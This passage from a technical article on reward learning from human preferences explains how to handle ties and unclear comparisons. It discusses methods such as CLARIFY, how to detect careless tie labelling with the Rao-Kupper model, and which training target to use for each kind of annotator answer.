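| Lee and colleagues | Ties or perfect choices | Simulated annotators | Ties did better on Quadruped |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Including ties or dropping them | Computed from measurements | Negligible difference |
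| Chen and colleagues | Tie models or clear pairs only | Automatic scores | Similar quality, smaller change from the reference model |
| Liu and colleagues | A tie model or forced winners | Language models | The tie model did better as ties became more common |

None of these ties came from a person. A researcher could compare keeping, dropping and modelling human ties using the votes that Metcalf and colleagues collected.

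### Using unclear pairs to choose better ones

An answer that is no use for training rewards can still help the developer choose the next pairs. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, use pairs that annotators couldn't compare in this way. The method has four steps:

1. Leave the unclear pairs out of the reward model's training data.
2. Train a second network that places every clip at a point in an abstract space. Clips from unclear pairs move closer together, and clips from clear pairs move apart.
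3. Work out which distances between clips have mostly led to clear answers.
4. Favour new pairs at those distances and, among these, ask about the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

The researchers tested this on nine simulated robot tasks. Their simulated annotator skipped a pair when the difference in returns was below a threshold, set at either 50% or 70% of an average clip's return, compared with 10% in *B-Pref*. CLARIFY had the highest average result in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and threshold, although some leads were small. With the 50% threshold, it also found many more clear pairs than a method that relied only on disagreement between reward models.

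| Task | Clear pairs, CLARIFY | Clear pairs, disagreement only |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% |
| Hammering | 63% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 69% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 16% |

CLARIFY's advantage was smaller with people. In three runs of 100 human answers each on the walking task, people could judge 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of the other method's. Their answers matched the simulator on 87% of the judged pairs for CLARIFY and 67% for the other method, and the trained robots earned average returns of 421 and 266, respectively. Three runs are few, but the difference in returns is large compared with the spread between runs.

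Choosing only the clearest pairs would be a mistake. When Mu and colleagues selected only the distances most likely to give a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They think the pairs became too similar to each other.

CLARIFY uses a single code for pairs that are "too similar to compare", which is closer to a tie than to a cannot-tell answer. If an annotator couldn't judge a clip because the robot was off the screen, moving that clip closer to its partner in the second step would teach the network that two very different behaviours are alike. A developer should therefore give that step only the pairs that looked too similar. The study didn't train a reward model on the unclear pairs with a target of 0.5, so it doesn't show that leaving them out was the best choice.

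### Current practice

Recent robot projects try not to count uncertain answers as ties. In *TrustRoboReward*, the AI annotator can label a comparison a tie only if it sees equal task completion. *Event2Reward* (2026) excludes unresolved comparisons. A narrow definition of a tie is easier to enforce with an AI annotator than with a crowd, but the same wording would work in instructions for human annotators.

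Language-model developers have often tried to avoid close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training. Qwen2's developers generated several responses to each prompt and paired the two that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

Chen and colleagues call it wasteful to discard ties when people have already judged the pairs. Qwen2's approach wastes no human judgments, because an automatic model chooses the pair, but it needs many responses to choose from, so they must be easy to generate. A simulator can also generate many trajectories easily. A developer with 200 recordings from a real robot can't be so selective, and most of those recordings may be close in quality.

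### Detecting overuse of the tie button

An annotator can also use "tie" to avoid thinking. Suppose someone answers "tie" on a random 30% of pairs and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. If ties are labelled 0.5, a true gap of 3 between two trajectories' scores is estimated as 1.5. Tie rates vary a lot even among experts, as in PPaint, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The annotator may need to see a bigger difference before choosing.

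The Rao-Kupper model helps to separate the two. For clips of equal value, the chance of a tie is $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. If an annotator calls a tie on a share $t$ of near-equal pairs, then

$$\nu = \frac{1+t}{1-t}.$$

An annotator who calls ties on 20% of near-equal pairs has a $\nu$ of 1.5, and one who calls ties on 60% has a $\nu$ of 4. At a gap of 2, the model predicts that they will call ties on 9% and 32% of pairs, respectively. At a gap of 4, even the second annotator should call ties on only 6% of pairs. A careless annotator's tie rate will stay at 30% whatever the gap.

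The 20 obvious pairs used to detect reversed votes can therefore also be used to detect careless ties. An annotator with a wide threshold should call about one of the 20 a tie, and the careless annotator about six. The gaps between the trajectories in each pair must be estimated from a simulator or from other people's votes, because a reward model trained on the careless annotator's own ties would underestimate them.

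For more direct evidence, the software can follow some of the ties with the question, "If you had to choose, which would you pick?" If an annotator's forced choices match other people's choices about half the time, the ties were probably real. If 70 out of 100 match, the annotator could see a difference and didn't report it. The forced choices also test Liu and colleagues' assumption that people choose at random when they have to break a tie.

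Ties can also cluster where two criteria conflict, for example when one robot is faster and the other steadier. An annotator who cares equally about both may have good reason to answer "tie" on many of these pairs. The developer can usually check whether this is the reason by asking for a short explanation on a few of them. The developer shouldn't discourage such ties, since they show how much speed the annotator would give up for steadiness.

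If annotators understand the task but have different thresholds, the developer can state the smallest difference that counts, or fit a separate $\nu$ for each person. Fitting $\nu$ requires many answers per annotator, whereas clarifying the instruction requires no extra answers. Defining ties too loosely may make the model slightly worse. Liu and colleagues' tie model did slightly worse with ties from Qwen2, which had labelled four times as many, and they suspect that Qwen2's standard was too lax.

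### A rule for each type of answer

| What the annotator reports | Training target | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| One clip is better | 1 or 0 | Nothing |
| The clips differ but are equally good | 0.5 | Keep these in particular, because they show how criteria trade off |
| The clips look alike | 0.5, or leave the pair out | Choose pairs that are further apart next time |
| Both clips fail, in full view | 0.5 if they are equally bad | Stop paying for more pairs like this |
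| The annotator couldn't see or follow a clip | None | Fix the view, allow a replay or ask someone else |
| The annotator didn't know what to judge | None | Clarify the instructions and ask again |

The 0.5 target is enough for most reward models. A Rao-Kupper or Davidson model is worth the extra work if the developer wants to predict ties, perhaps to avoid asking about them, or if annotators have very different thresholds.

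When several people judge a pair, the developer can average the targets and ignore the cannot-tell answers. If two annotators choose the first clip, two call it a tie and one can't tell, the target is $(1+1+0.5+0.5)/4 = 0.75$. If most annotators can't tell, discarding the pair is safer, since the few who did answer may have been guessing.

Older datasets often use a single "equal" code for both ties and doubt, as *AlignDiff* does. The developer can show annotators about 50 of those pairs again, with separate buttons for "tie" and "unsure". Unless nearly all of them turn out to be true ties, I would leave out the whole category, because a false tie can cancel several good labels, while losing a true one usually does little harm.
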